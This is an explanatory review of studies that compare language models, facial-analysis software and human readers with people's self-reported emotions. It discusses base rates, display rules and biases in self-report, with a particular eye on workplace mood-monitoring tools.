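In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared language models with human readers on 729 posts from 123 social media users in the United States. The users chose all the emotions they believed each of their posts expressed, from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Six other people then labelled each post. Three matched the user's age group, gender and race, and three differed in at least two of these. Five language models from 2023 and 2024 also labelled the posts: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

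For a given emotion, precision is the share of a reader's labels that the author also chose, and recall is the share of the author's labels that the reader found. Li and colleagues took a majority vote within each group and averaged the results over the emotions:

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Readers similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
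| Other readers | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The language models did better because they found more of the emotions the authors had chosen. Their labels were no more likely to match the author's than those of similar readers, and on average about six in ten did not match. Part of the difference in recall may come from majority voting. If one reader chooses "joy", another "excitement" and a third "love", no label has a majority and all three are dropped. Li and colleagues found that the language models generally agreed with one another more than the human readers did, so voting would remove fewer of their labels.

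Readers similar to a post's author did as well as the models, or better, on grief, sadness and curiosity. Telling the models the author's age, gender and race changed F1 by a statistically significant amount, but the median post scored 0.4 with or without that information.

Both people and models did best when the post named the feeling or contained a phrase such as "thank you", and worst when the post gave few clues. In one post with few clues, the writer introduced a pet dove, added a smiley, and chose the labels love, excitement and optimism. Posts from longer Reddit discussions were also difficult, as were posts that seemed emotional but that their writers had labelled "neutral". Some of the writers' labels looked careless, but the researchers kept them because no outsider could prove them wrong.

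These scores measure how well readers recover the emotion authors meant to express, which may differ from what the authors felt. If someone posted a cheerful holiday picture on a miserable day and labelled it "joy", a model that also chose "joy" would be scored as correct.

### Felt and expressed emotion in the same post

In *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026) asked 1,101 people in the UK and Ireland to recall events that had caused a particular emotion and that they had posted about with a picture. For each of 7,200 posts, the person who posted it recorded the emotions the event had caused and, separately, the emotions the post expressed. Three readers then tried to reconstruct that person's answers for 1,440 of the posts.

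When the researchers scored the answers against the expressed emotion, individual readers reached an F1 of 0.47. CLIP, an image-and-text model from 2021 that they had trained on the other posts, reached 0.51. Qwen3-VL-8B, a 2025 vision-language model with no such training, reached 0.49. CLIP was significantly better than individual readers but not significantly better than a majority vote of three.

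In about 10% of the posts, the author's main felt emotion differed from the main emotion they expressed. On these posts, F1 was 0.25 lower than on the full set for readers and 0.21 lower for CLIP. Only the expressed emotion counted as correct, so some answers scored as wrong may have matched the felt emotion. Authors often left out negative emotions they had felt but rarely added ones they had not. The true mismatch rate may be higher than 10%, since each author reported both emotions in the same survey and may have made the answers consistent.

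Combining several readers' labels for the social media posts raised F1 only from 0.47 to 0.48. Voting helped much more with acted speech. In *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition*, Italian speakers were told which emotion to express. Single listeners identified it 66% of the time, while the most common answer among five listeners was right for 79% of the recordings. Voting can correct individual mistakes, but it cannot supply information that every reader lacks. The readers of the posts agreed with one another more (0.57) than with the writers, which suggests that they often misread the posts in the same way.

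Readers often didn't know about the event behind the post. Bagdon and colleagues compared readers' descriptions of the event with the author's and divided them into four groups by similarity. F1 was 0.34 in the least similar group and 0.61 in the most similar. CLIP's F1 rose from 0.51 to 0.60 when they trained and tested it on the authors' descriptions of the events instead of the text of the posts. The pictures added almost nothing, and replacing them with random ones barely changed CLIP's score. A model that reads an employee's messages would have a similar problem if it didn't know what had happened to her that morning.

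### Customers, disputes and comments

Polite phrases can mislead observers in conversations too. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (Labat, Demeester and Hoste, 2025), 179 people played customers in written conversations with a supposed chatbot. The chatbot was really a person who steered them towards a good or bad mood. Each participant later labelled the emotions in their own first conversation, and three outside annotators labelled the same messages.

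The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but also allows several annotators and several labels per message. Alpha was 0.61 among the annotators but averaged 0.21 between an annotator and a participant. Participants often reported relief, fear or admiration that the annotators did not detect. The annotators often saw gratitude or desire that participants did not report, probably because of words such as "thank you" and "want". They sometimes chose gratitude when participants reported relief.

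Some of this disagreement may come from different uses of the word "emotion". A customer who writes "I want a refund" may not think of wanting as an emotion. The participants were also playing a role and labelled their messages afterwards, so the figure may differ for real customers. The comparison did not include a model, but one trained on the annotators' labels would learn to treat thanks as a feeling, as they did.

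Software has matched people's reports more closely in angry exchanges. Rakshit, Hale and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution*, analysed online disputes in which pairs of participants played the buyer and seller of a basketball shirt. Across 1,938 disputes, the average anger score from GPT-4o, run in June 2024, had a correlation of 0.54 with self-reported frustration. The correlation was 0.29 for an older classifier, a version of Google's T5 trained on Twitter posts. Squaring the correlations shows that GPT-4o's score accounted for about 30% of the variation in reported frustration and T5's for about 8%.

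However, the participants were reporting behaviour. The questionnaire asked whether they and the other party had "expressed frustration", and the researchers averaged the answers from both sides. A buyer who was furious but stayed polite could truthfully give a low rating. GPT-4o also had advantages besides being newer. It saw the earlier messages and some labelled examples, and it could answer "neutral", while T5 had to assign an emotion to each message in isolation and labelled "Huh?" as joy.

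Rakshit and colleagues also used the emotion scores to predict how people felt about the result, the fairness of the process, the other party and themselves. In a sample of 406 disputes, GPT-4o's scores explained an average of 27% of the variation in these feelings, compared with 11% for T5's. This is closer to a test of felt emotion, but angry disputes more often ended without agreement, so the scores may partly have predicted disappointment with the outcome.

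Models can also use a written comment to predict a person's overall rating of an experience. In *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026), GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, read survey comments from 9,977 baseball fans and predicted how each had rated their visit to a game. About two-thirds of the predictions were within one point of the fan's own rating, and just over a third were exactly right. If most fans gave similar ratings, always guessing the most common one would also often come within a point, so the model should be compared with that baseline. Its predictions were about one point too low on average. One likely reason is that fans wrote about whatever was most vivid or frustrating, so someone who enjoyed the game might complain only about the parking.

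### Conversations with chatbots

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used a language model to check more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for signs of loneliness, affection, dependence and similar things. They also surveyed more than 4,000 users in November 2024, and could compare survey answers with conversations for about 400 of them. Users who agreed that they considered ChatGPT a friend had a larger share of conversations in which the model found such signs.

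In a separate trial, 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who reported more loneliness at the start tended to show more of these signs in their conversations. Both results compare groups of people, so they do not show that the classifiers could tell when a particular user felt lonely.

The classifiers also responded to the topic of conversation. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to discuss personal subjects, such as a treasured memory, and the classifiers found more signs of emotion in their conversations. Because the assignment was random, the increase came from the topic and not from existing differences in how people felt. A user whose conversations suddenly contain more signs of vulnerability may be feeling worse, or may have started using the chatbot to write a memoir.

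Phang and colleagues expect some misclassification and treat the results as general patterns, not precise descriptions of individual conversations. Long conversations are a particular problem because one flagged message was enough to flag the whole conversation.

Even when averaged over a group, emotion measured from text can differ from self-reports. In a small trial described in *GenAI-DBT* (2026), the language of people using a chatbot that teaches mindfulness became more positive than that of people using a general chatbot, but the two groups' self-reported moods did not differ significantly. The trial may have been too small to detect a difference in mood, or the chatbot may have taught people to write more positively without making them feel much better. Either way, a company that measured only the text would have reported a success. *Beyond Her* (2026), a study of AI companions, relied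 on self-reports for all its measures of emotion, partly because people express their feelings only weakly in text.

### Newer language models

Recent models agree with human annotators better than older ones do. In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026), replacing GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, with Gemini 3.5 Flash raised average agreement with annotators from 0.61 to 0.74, where 1 is perfect. In *Chiaroscuro for Emotions* (2026), GPT-5.5 reached an F1 of about 67% on sentences without explicit emotional cues. Annotators also supplied the reference labels for that test, so the score does not measure how well the model would match people's own reports.

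Newer models still have more trouble recognizing feelings that people hold back than feelings they show. In written Chinese scenarios from *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026), GPT-5 scored 66.9 for apparent emotions and 57.6 for hidden ones. In one scenario, a junior employee responded to criticism with a restrained challenge. Most models identified the employee's feeling as hurt, but the correct answer was dissatisfaction.

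*CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, May 2026) is the most recent of these tests to use people's own labels. It collected accounts of emotional events from 1,000 people, who also reported which emotions they had felt and how strongly. Five outside readers judged each of 500 accounts. In the table, F1 is the average over individual accounts, and lower error is better.

| | F1, positive emotions | F1, negative emotions | Error in intensity, positive | Error in intensity, negative |
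|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human readers | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.24 |

The models were better than individual readers at naming negative emotions and worse at naming positive ones. Pooling all the labels before calculating F1 largely removes the readers' advantage on positive emotions, with scores of 0.53 for readers, 0.52 for GPT-5.2 and 0.54 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models' smaller errors in intensity are weaker evidence, since a model can reduce its average error by giving ratings near the middle of the scale.

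The test also favoured the software, because participants chose an event that mattered to them and described it in about 95 words, with a chatbot asking questions to draw out the details. Few work messages include that much detail. Companies have released newer models since GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so these results don't show how large the gap is at the end of 2026.

Models improved when Sun and colleagues gave them participants' own ratings of how they had seen the event, such as how much control they felt they had. Error in the intensity of positive emotions fell by 0.032 for GPT-5.2 and 0.047 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the models instead worked from their own written guesses about how the person had seen the event, their F1 for negative emotions fell by 0.103 and 0.055, respectively.

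## Why do expressions and reported feelings diverge?

Even software that detected facial movements perfectly would disagree with many self-reports, because people often feel an emotion without making the expected face. In *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) combined studies of happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise to measure how often each emotion came with its predicted expression, such as a scowl in anger.

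### How often the expected face appears

Durán and Fernández-Dols found that the complete predicted expression accompanied the emotion about 13% of the time on average in studies that used FACS to look for it. The average rose to 23% when they also counted partial expressions. They found an average correlation of 0.30 between how strongly people said they felt an emotion and how strongly their faces showed the predicted expression. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise. They conclude that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted facial signals.

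Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same results. They noted that the association is up to 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the effects in earlier meta-analyses across personality and social psychology. They also objected that Durán and Fernández-Dols had left out studies that followed changes within individuals, and had kept studies of amusement out of the main analysis of happiness. They argued that a fuller set of studies would have produced even larger effects. The within-person studies matter here because a tool that tracks someone's mood over a day depends on how closely that person's expressions change with their feelings.

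A correlation of 0.30 between expressions and reported emotion can be strong evidence that emotions affect faces without reliably showing how one employee felt at a given moment. In a study of 400 people, a correlation of that size would be about six standard errors from zero, so it would be very unlikely to be due to chance. But it accounts for only 9% of the variation in reported emotion. If both measures follow a normal distribution, a person with a stronger expression than most would also report a stronger emotion than most about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

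The meta-analysis measures reliability, or how often people make a certain face when they feel the emotion. It doesn't measure specificity, or how rarely they make that face otherwise, and Barrett and colleagues found that most studies leave this out. A face that people made in only 13% of angry moments could still be a good sign of anger if they almost never made it at other times.

### From a scowl back to anger

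Bayes' rule shows how reliability and specificity combine with the frequency of anger itself:

p(anger | scowl) = p(scowl | anger) × p(anger) / [p(scowl | anger) × p(anger) + p(scowl | no anger) × p(no anger)]

Published estimates of how often people scowl when angry vary. *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions*, an opinion essay in Scientific American, gives about 35% for people in urban cultures, counting partial scowls. *Weaknesses in Emotion Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, an Association for Psychological Science press release about Barrett and colleagues' review, gives about 25%. The review itself gives an average of 22% across emotions, with a range from 11% to 35%.

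Suppose the highest figure is right and a worker scowls in 35% of the moments when she is angry. If we also assume that she is angry in 5% of moments and scowls in 10% of the others, then in 2,000 moments she is angry 100 times and scowls in 35 of them. She also scowls in 190 of the 1,900 moments when she isn't angry, so only 35 of her 225 scowls, or about 16%, occur when she is angry.

For this worker, a tool that labelled every scowl "anger" would be right in 87% of the 2,000 moments, while one that never reported anger would be right in 95%. Using scowls to detect anger therefore makes the labels less accurate. A scowl is still some evidence of anger, since it raises the probability from 5% to 16%, but 16% is too low to justify the label.

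The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Situation | Scowls when angry | Scowls when not angry | Moments of anger | Scowls that mean anger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 35% | 10% | 5% | 16% |
| Anger always produces a scowl | 100% | 10% | 5% | 34% |
| Hardly any other scowls | 35% | 1% | 5% | 65% |
| Many scowls of concentration | 35% | 25% | 5% | 7% |
| A heated dispute | 35% | 10% | 30% | 60% |
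| A rare but distinctive face | 13% | 0.5% | 5% | 58% |

Even if people scowled every time they were angry, about two-thirds of this worker's scowls would have another cause. Excluding those scowls helps much more, and so does using the tool where anger is common. This may partly explain why software did comparatively well in the online disputes that Rakshit and colleagues studied.

The same rule is easier to extend when written as odds:

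odds of anger after the scowl = odds before × p(scowl | anger) / p(scowl | no anger)

Here the prior odds of anger are 1 to 19 and the likelihood ratio is 3.5, so the odds rise to about 0.18, a probability of 16%. If the tool also detects a raised voice, and raised voices are ten times as common in anger as otherwise, the odds become 1.8 and the probability 65%. This calculation assumes that the two cues are related only through anger. It would overstate the evidence if the worker were squinting and shouting because the room was noisy and badly lit.

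### Actors who were trying to show emotion

Some expressions may be missing because people hide their feelings. Professional actors try to show feelings, and *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (Le Mau, Hoemann et al., 2021) examined 604 photographs of actors portraying detailed scenarios. In one scenario, a biker leaves a bar just as a man in a Porsche reverses into his motorcycle. Three experts coded the facial movements, and 839 people rated the scenarios for 13 emotions without seeing the photographs.

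The researchers then scored how closely each pose matched the expression that earlier work had proposed for that emotion:

match = 2 × number of shared action units / total number of action units in both

One proposed expression for anger consists of units 4, 5, 7 and 23 (lowered brow, raised upper eyelids, tightened eyelids and tightened lips). A pose with units 4, 7 and 25 (parted lips) shares units 4 and 7 with it, so its score is 2 × 2 / (4 + 3) = 0.57. The typical score reached 0.4, the threshold for a moderate match, for only four emotions: happiness, fear, surprise and awe, which had just two photographs.

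The actors scowled in about 30% of their anger poses, and about half of all their scowls went with other emotions. An observer who called every scowl angry would therefore have been right about half the time, but only because anger was common in these photographs: it was the main emotion in 128 of the 604 scenarios, or 21%. These figures imply about 38 scowls in the anger poses and another 38 in the remaining 476, a rate of 8%. If an office worker scowled at the same rates but was angry 5% of the time, about 16% of the scowls would occur during anger, as in the first example.

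Stronger emotion did not make the faces easier to read. In the 444 most intense scenarios, the actors matched the proposed expressions no more closely than they did overall. Averaged over nine emotions, the share of these expressions that appeared with the wrong emotion rose from 58% to 77%. This may be because the intense scenarios tended to involve several emotions at once. A developer who kept only a tool's readings from highly emotional moments could therefore end up with worse labels.

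Observers relied more on the scenario than on the face. Le Mau and colleagues had other people rate each photograph alone or together with its scenario. Ratings of the two together typically correlated at 0.84 with ratings of the scenario alone and at 0.66 with ratings of the face alone. In an example from *Context Reconsidered*, a close-up of Serena Williams's face takes on a different meaning once the viewer learns that she has just beaten her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open.

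The photographs do not show how people's faces move when they feel something. Readers judged which emotion was "correct" from the scenario, and nobody recorded what the actors felt. An actor posing for a book of portraits may also avoid the most obvious expression. But these actors wanted to convey emotion, so suppression is unlikely to explain the variety in their expressions.

### Explanations for the variety

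Supporters of basic emotion theory, most closely associated with the psychologist Paul Ekman, also expect expressions to vary. They hold that each emotion has a typical expression, which other influences modify. These include display rules (social norms about which feelings to show), attempts to control one's feelings, cultural "accents", differences in facial muscles and measurement errors.

Barrett and colleagues think the variation is too large for this explanation. They argue that people fit their expressions to the situation, so an angry person might scowl at one moment and laugh or keep a straight face at another. *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* (Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues, 2019) investigates appraisal theories, which connect parts of an expression to how a person evaluates events. On such a theory, raised brows might mean that something was unexpected,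 whether or not the person was pleased about it.

The disagreement over why expressions and feelings diverge affects what developers can achieve. If each emotion has a typical expression that people modify, a good enough model might learn to correct for the modifications. If people instead construct expressions to suit the situation, there is no fixed pattern to find in the face, and a model must learn what a movement means in each setting.

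Other researchers think the main problem is that most studies measure too little. In an article published alongside Barrett and colleagues' review, Alan Cowen, Disa Sauter, Jessica Tracy and Dacher Keltner argue that people express more than 20 emotions through the face, voice and body together, in ways that vary with culture and situation. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) supports part of this view. It derives 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences from 45,231 videos of people's reactions in North America, Europe and Japan. A tool with seven emotion labels discards some of that information. But a dimension that distinguishes emotions across thousands of videos, like a correlation of 0.30, can still be a poor guide to what one person feels at one moment.

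Whichever theory is right, a tool's output can differ from a person's report for several specific reasons, and a researcher can look for each in the data.

### Faces meant for other people

A hotel receptionist may smile at every guest because her job requires it. The sociologist Arlie Hochschild introduced the term "emotional labour" in 1983 for the work of managing feelings and their display as part of a paid job. She distinguished surface acting, in which workers change only what they show, from deep acting, in which they try to change what they feel. Surface acting makes a worker's expression diverge from the feeling she reports, whereas a receptionist who succeeds at deep acting will also report the good mood she shows.

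Children learn early to smile when they are disappointed. Barrett and colleagues describe an experiment by the psychologist Pamela Cole in which preschool children received a beautifully wrapped but disappointing present, such as a broken pair of sunglasses. The children smiled and thanked the adult who gave it, but their slumped shoulders, lowered eyes and negative remarks suggested they were not pleased.

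An audience can also make people show a feeling they would otherwise hide. In two field studies of judo fighters who had just won their matches, 8 of 55 winners in the first study and 25 of 119 in the second produced a Duchenne smile. This smile raises the cheeks as well as the corners of the mouth and is widely seen as the sign of real happiness. All eight smiles in the first study came while the winner was interacting with someone. Contact with the audience predicted the smiles better than the winners' reported happiness did.

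If a mismatch arises because someone is adjusting their expression for other people, the gap between face and report should change with the audience. A receptionist should look happier than she says she feels while she serves guests, and the gap should shrink when she goes into the back office. A fault in the camera or the model would be unlikely to follow her schedule so closely. Most mismatches should also lean towards the feeling the job requires, which for a debt collector might be sternness.

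More context can help a model identify when a smile is unreliable, but not always what the person feels. If the receptionist smiles at 95% of guests when she is content and at 95% when she is fed up, the ratio in the odds formula is 1, so her smile doesn't change the odds that she is content, however good the model is.

A better model would help only if real and deliberate expressions looked different. An older theory holds that some facial muscles move only when people feel the emotion, so a hidden feeling still shows on the face and a false smile lacks some of the movements of a real one. Zloteanu and Krumhuber (2021), in *Expression Authenticity*, report that neither laboratory nor naturalistic studies strongly support the existence of such muscles. They also write that people can convincingly display feelings they do not have, and that observers are poor at telling these displays from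 genuine ones. Some signals, such as blushing, are harder to control, and the children with the broken sunglasses gave themselves away through posture and words. Recording more than the face may therefore recover part of what people hide.

### Working alone

If display rules were the main reason for mismatches, faces should follow feelings more closely when people are alone. If expressions are mainly signals to other people, faces should instead show less. The mostly "neutral" faces in Kaur and colleagues' office study fit the signalling view, since people at a desk often have no audience. But mild feelings would also leave a face still, and Zloteanu and Krumhuber note that the signalling view does not adequately explain why people sometimes smile when alone.

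If people show less emotion on their faces because they are alone, the tool's output will stay nearly flat while their reports vary. Agreement should improve when the same person joins a video call and has someone to react to. Researchers need to compare calls and solitary work that people rated as equally pleasant, because otherwise stronger feelings during the calls could explain the improvement.

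Electrodes on the face can show whether a better camera tool would help. If they pick up faint muscle activity that varies with the reported feelings, more sensitive software might eventually detect it too. If the muscles are still, no model of the face can recover the feeling. In their automated-driving study, van Elburg and colleagues found no fearful reactions that the software had missed, which suggests the second case, at least for visible movement.

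Context can partly take the place of an expression. Given data showing that a worker has just lost an hour's work to a crash, a model can predict that she is annoyed. But this prediction is based on how people usually feel after a crash, so it will be wrong for a worker who had a backup.

### Movements with other causes

Tools can misread many facial movements besides those of yawning and concentration. People in the United States and Europe briefly raise their eyebrows to greet friends. Barrett and colleagues cite observations that Samoans and other Polynesians also use this movement to mean "yes". It consists of action units 1 and 2, which are also part of the proposed expressions of surprise and fear. A tool that analyzes only the face could therefore mistake a greeting or a "yes" for either emotion.

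When the activity causes the divergence, the tool's labels follow what a person is doing more closely than what they feel. "Anger" labels should become more frequent whenever a worker reads dense text, even on days when she reports being content, and "surprise" labels should cluster around greetings. A researcher can check this by comparing moments with the same reported feeling but different activities. If the labels still differ, the activity is influencing them in some way that the report does not capture.

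Context can do more to remove this cause than any of the others. Suppose a worker is angry 5% of the time and scowls in 35% of her angry moments, whether or not she is reading. She also scowls in 25% of her calm moments while reading and in 5% of her other calm moments. She is then angry during 7% of her scowls while reading and 27% of her other scowls. A model with data on what she is doing can treat the two kinds of scowl differently, but it should not label either "anger" without further evidence.

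Context can also mislead a model. If it learns that reading usually goes with concentration, it may label someone as concentrating when she is upset by an insulting email. Developers can check for this by testing the model on moments when people reported feelings that were unusual for what they were doing.

### Cameras, faces and groups

Some mismatches arise from how the face is filmed. A camera above the monitor can make a level brow look lowered, and poor light can hide a smile. Barrett and colleagues cite a 2017 competition in which software coded facial movements in everyday images with less than 83% accuracy, although the best programs of the time exceeded 90% under ideal conditions. The human codes used as the correct answers may also have contained errors.

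Facial muscles also vary in size and arrangement from person to person, and some people lack parts of certain muscles. Two people can therefore look different when they make the same effort to smile, or have different feelings even though their faces look the same at rest.

An error of this kind usually appears as an offset that stays the same for a given person or camera while feelings change. The cleanest check is to film the same face from two angles at once. The person's feeling is identical in both recordings, so any difference in the output must come from the recording or the software. Baseline correction, better lighting and training on more varied pictures can remove much of this error, because somebody can verify which facial movement occurred.

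Differences between groups are harder to interpret. If software gives women higher sadness scores than men who report the same mood, it may be misreading women's faces, or the women may be moving their faces differently. Researchers can check the movements with human coders or electrodes. If the software has coded them wrongly, better training data should help.

A tool can detect facial movements correctly and still assign them the wrong emotion. Barrett and colleagues describe how Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea interpret a wide-eyed, gasping face as a threat, while most emotion tools would label it as fear. A better camera would not fix this error. A developer would have to find out what people in the group feel and intend when they make the face, which could also vary by situation.

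### Labels from observers

A tool that learns from annotators will also learn their mistakes. Barrett and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged scowling faces "determined" or "puzzled" after hearing stories that suggested those states. Annotators who see only the face and a short list of emotions can't make such judgments. The Scientific American essay criticises a study of more than six million internet videos because the raters who supplied its training labels could choose only emotion words such as "angry", not physical descriptions such as "scowling", and had no way to confirm what anyone in the videos felt.

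The other pictures in an annotator's batch can also influence a label. In another experiment described in Barrett and colleagues' review, children and adults sorted faces ranging from neutral to scowling into "calm" and "upset". People who saw many scowls needed a stronger scowl before they called a face upset. An annotator could therefore label the same face differently in a batch of film stills than in a batch of office recordings.

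To find out whether the labels are responsible, a researcher needs the tool's output, outside observers' judgements and the person's own report for the same clips. If the labels are responsible, the tool will agree with the observers and make the same mistakes. More training data from the same kind of annotator will then improve its agreement with observers but barely change its agreement with self-reports. El-Tawil and colleagues' results for arousal in unscripted speech fit this pattern.

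Researchers can test whether the old labels limit a model by training the same model on people's own reports and testing it on people who were not in the training data. Training a larger model on the old labels cannot answer this question. If the retrained model improves, the old labels were limiting it. If it doesn't, the recordings may contain too little information about the feeling, or the new reports may be too few or too inconsistent to learn from.

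### One report for many moments

A mismatch can also arise when the tool is right at every moment, because people give some moments more weight than others when they summarise a period, while software usually counts them all equally. If this is the cause, the tool should agree with quick ratings made during the period but disagree with the overall entry. Mismatches should also be concentrated in periods when feelings changed. Choosing a different time window for the analysis helps in only some of these cases.

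This disagreement would remain even with a more accurate facial model. More frequent reports would remove it but interrupt people more often. A developer could also train a model to predict the overall entry from the whole sequence, so that it learned, for example, to give the ending more weight. But people may summarise in different ways, and the model would need enough entries from each person to learn how they do it.

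### When several causes overlap

Almost any of these causes could explain why the accountant's tool recorded "anger" while she wrote "focused." The mismatch alone cannot show which one is responsible, but a few changes could.

If the label persists while she rests at the same desk, her face or the camera angle is the likely cause, and moving the camera would help show which. If the label appears only during difficult work, separate ratings of concentration and irritation can show which one it tracks. Outside observers can judge the same clips to show whether people would make the same mistake as the tool. If the label depends on neither the task nor the camera, but comes and goes with events that would annoy most people, the tool may have detected irritation she left out of her diary.

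## Are people's own reports the ground truth?

The accountant may have left irritation out of her diary because she forgot it, because she didn't want her manager to read about it, or because "focused" was the nearest word she had for a mixture of interest and annoyance. People do misreport their feelings in these ways, but each affects some reports much more than others, and finding an error in a report doesn't show that the software was right.

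### Remembering a feeling

People can attend directly to what they feel right now, but they have to reconstruct how they felt last month. In *Belief and Feeling*, Robinson and Clore (2002) proposed that people do this by recalling particular events if they can, and otherwise by relying on general beliefs, such as "I'm a cheerful person".

Response times support the model. *Belief and Feeling in Self-reports of Emotion* (Robinson and Barrett, 2009) describes experiments in which people judged their emotions over periods of different lengths. Up to a few weeks, longer periods took longer to judge, as one would expect if people were recalling and combining events. Beyond a few weeks, judgements became somewhat faster as the period grew, which suggests that people had stopped searching their memories and were answering from beliefs.

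Those beliefs can distort the answers. Men's and women's reports of emotion differ more when people describe their feelings in general or in the past than when they describe the present moment, probably because people believe women are more emotional. In their own experiments, Robinson and Barrett had students rate emotion words as quickly as they could. When the ratings covered a long period, the fastest answers matched the students' self-esteem most closely, but ratings of the present moment did not show this pattern. A half-hourly diary is therefore less prone to this distortion than a monthly wellbeing survey, though people can still forget moments of strong emotion, as some of the office workers did.

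Even when people recall an experience that has just ended, they give some moments more weight than others. In *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) showed 32 students short film clips, such as penguins diving off a glacier or a medical film of an amputation. The students moved a knob to show how they felt from second to second, then rated their overall pleasure or displeasure after each clip. Some clips were about three times as long as others.

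For each student, the researchers correlated the overall ratings with the strongest feeling during each clip plus the feeling at the end. The average correlation was 0.78 for pleasant clips and 0.69 for unpleasant ones. Once they accounted for the peak and the end, a clip's length made almost no difference to its overall rating.

This peak-end rule can produce odd judgements. *When More Pain is Preferred to Less* (1993) describes an experiment in which people judged someone else's discomfort from a series of ratings. They thought 2, 5, 8, 4 was much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, although it was the same series with an extra period of discomfort. The longer series has a higher total (19, compared with 15) but a lower average of its peak and end (6, compared with 8).

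However, the peak-end rule doesn't show that people ignore the rest of an experience. The film clips changed little as they went on, so their peaks, endings and averages were often similar. A later meta-analysis, *All’s well that ends (and peaks) well*, combined 174 results and found a strong correlation (0.58) between overall judgements and the peak and end, but the average of all the moments predicted the judgements about equally well.

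An overall judgement that follows the peak and the end is also not necessarily a mistake, because it is the better measure of how people will remember the day. A company that wants to know how much unpleasant time its staff went through should add up momentary ratings instead.

### Giving the expected answer

People may also report what they think the person asking wants to hear, or what seems socially acceptable. Moulds, Meyer and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring effects of response biases in affect induction procedures*, tested whether this could explain the moods people report in experiments. They assigned 121 people to happy, sad or neutral groups. The happy group saw pictures of friends, lovers and babies while listening to Mozart. The sad group saw victims of war and famine while listening to the theme from *Schindler's List*. The neutral group saw everyday scenes with crowd noise.

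Half of the participants in each condition rated how happy or sad every picture made them feel, and the other half only looked. Everyone then marked how strongly they felt each of 20 moods on a line 116 millimetres long. The researchers subtracted the average for unpleasant moods from the average for pleasant ones:

| | Sad pictures | Neutral pictures | Happy pictures | Gap between happy and sad |
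|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only looked | −27.9 | 19.6 | 51.0 | 78.9 |
| Rated each picture | −6.6 | 15.7 | 36.7 | 43.3 |

Moulds and colleagues reasoned that people who were only giving the expected answer would answer the same way about the same pictures whether or not they had rated them. The gap was much smaller among those who had rated the pictures (p = 0.015), so the researchers concluded that the reports partly reflected real feelings.

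This reasoning assumes that the pressure to give the expected answer was equally strong in both groups, which may not be true. People who had only looked at the pictures may have exaggerated more, because the questionnaire was their first chance to show that they had found them sad. Moulds and colleagues accept that bias may have been stronger in this group. If it was, bias could explain the whole difference between the groups, so the experiment is only weak evidence against that explanation.

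The experiment also tested facial software against the mood condition the researchers had assigned to each person, a standard that came from neither the reports nor the faces. The reports differed between the conditions as intended, but FaceReader's valence scores, from 99 recordings, did not differ significantly. Among the 93 people with enough usable video, the correlation between the software's valence scores and their reports was −0.001.

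With 93 people, the data are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.2, so this doesn't prove that the faces carried no information. The study also compared different people, each watching alone, and the researchers changed cameras halfway through. But if the reports were biased, the software did not reveal what people actually felt.

These participants had little to lose by admitting to a bad mood. A worker whose manager can read her diary has more reason to write something acceptable, which will usually make her seem more content and busy than she is. A researcher could estimate the size of this error by randomly assigning workers to keep either an anonymous diary or a named one, and comparing the two groups.

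### Words and scales

Some people have trouble recognising their own emotions, a trait psychologists call alexithymia. Others know they feel good or bad but do not distinguish further. Moulds and colleagues describe this as low emotional granularity, and point out that "happy" may mean a specific emotion to one person and any pleasant feeling to another. A questionnaire can cause the same problem by leaving words out, since an excited person may tick "happy" if "excited" isn't listed.

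This kind of error affects categories more than valence. If someone uses "angry" for every unpleasant feeling, her reports are poor evidence that a tool has mislabeled her anger as sadness, but they can still show that it has labeled a bad mood as a good one.

People also use rating scales differently. Suppose two workers have the same three feelings, but one rates them 20, 60 and 100 while the other rates them 50, 60 and 70. Subtracting each person's average and dividing by their standard deviation makes the two sets of ratings identical. But if the first worker actually has stronger moods, the same correction removes a real difference. A researcher can't tell from the ratings alone which is the case.

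### What people can know about their own minds

These errors all arise when people remember, describe or disclose a feeling. A more basic question is whether they know what they feel in the first place. Philosophers say that people have first-person authority over their own minds. In *Knowing and Expressing Ourselves*, Winokur (2021) explains this as meaning that others owe them a special sort of deference when they describe their current mental states. If someone says that her tooth hurts, others normally believe her without asking for evidence.

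People have much less authority over why they feel something than over what they feel. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people usually explain their reactions by choosing a plausible cause, not by observing what happened in their minds. In one study they discuss, people with insomnia blamed stress or anxiety and overlooked causes such as an overheated room. Such an explanation is correct only if the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

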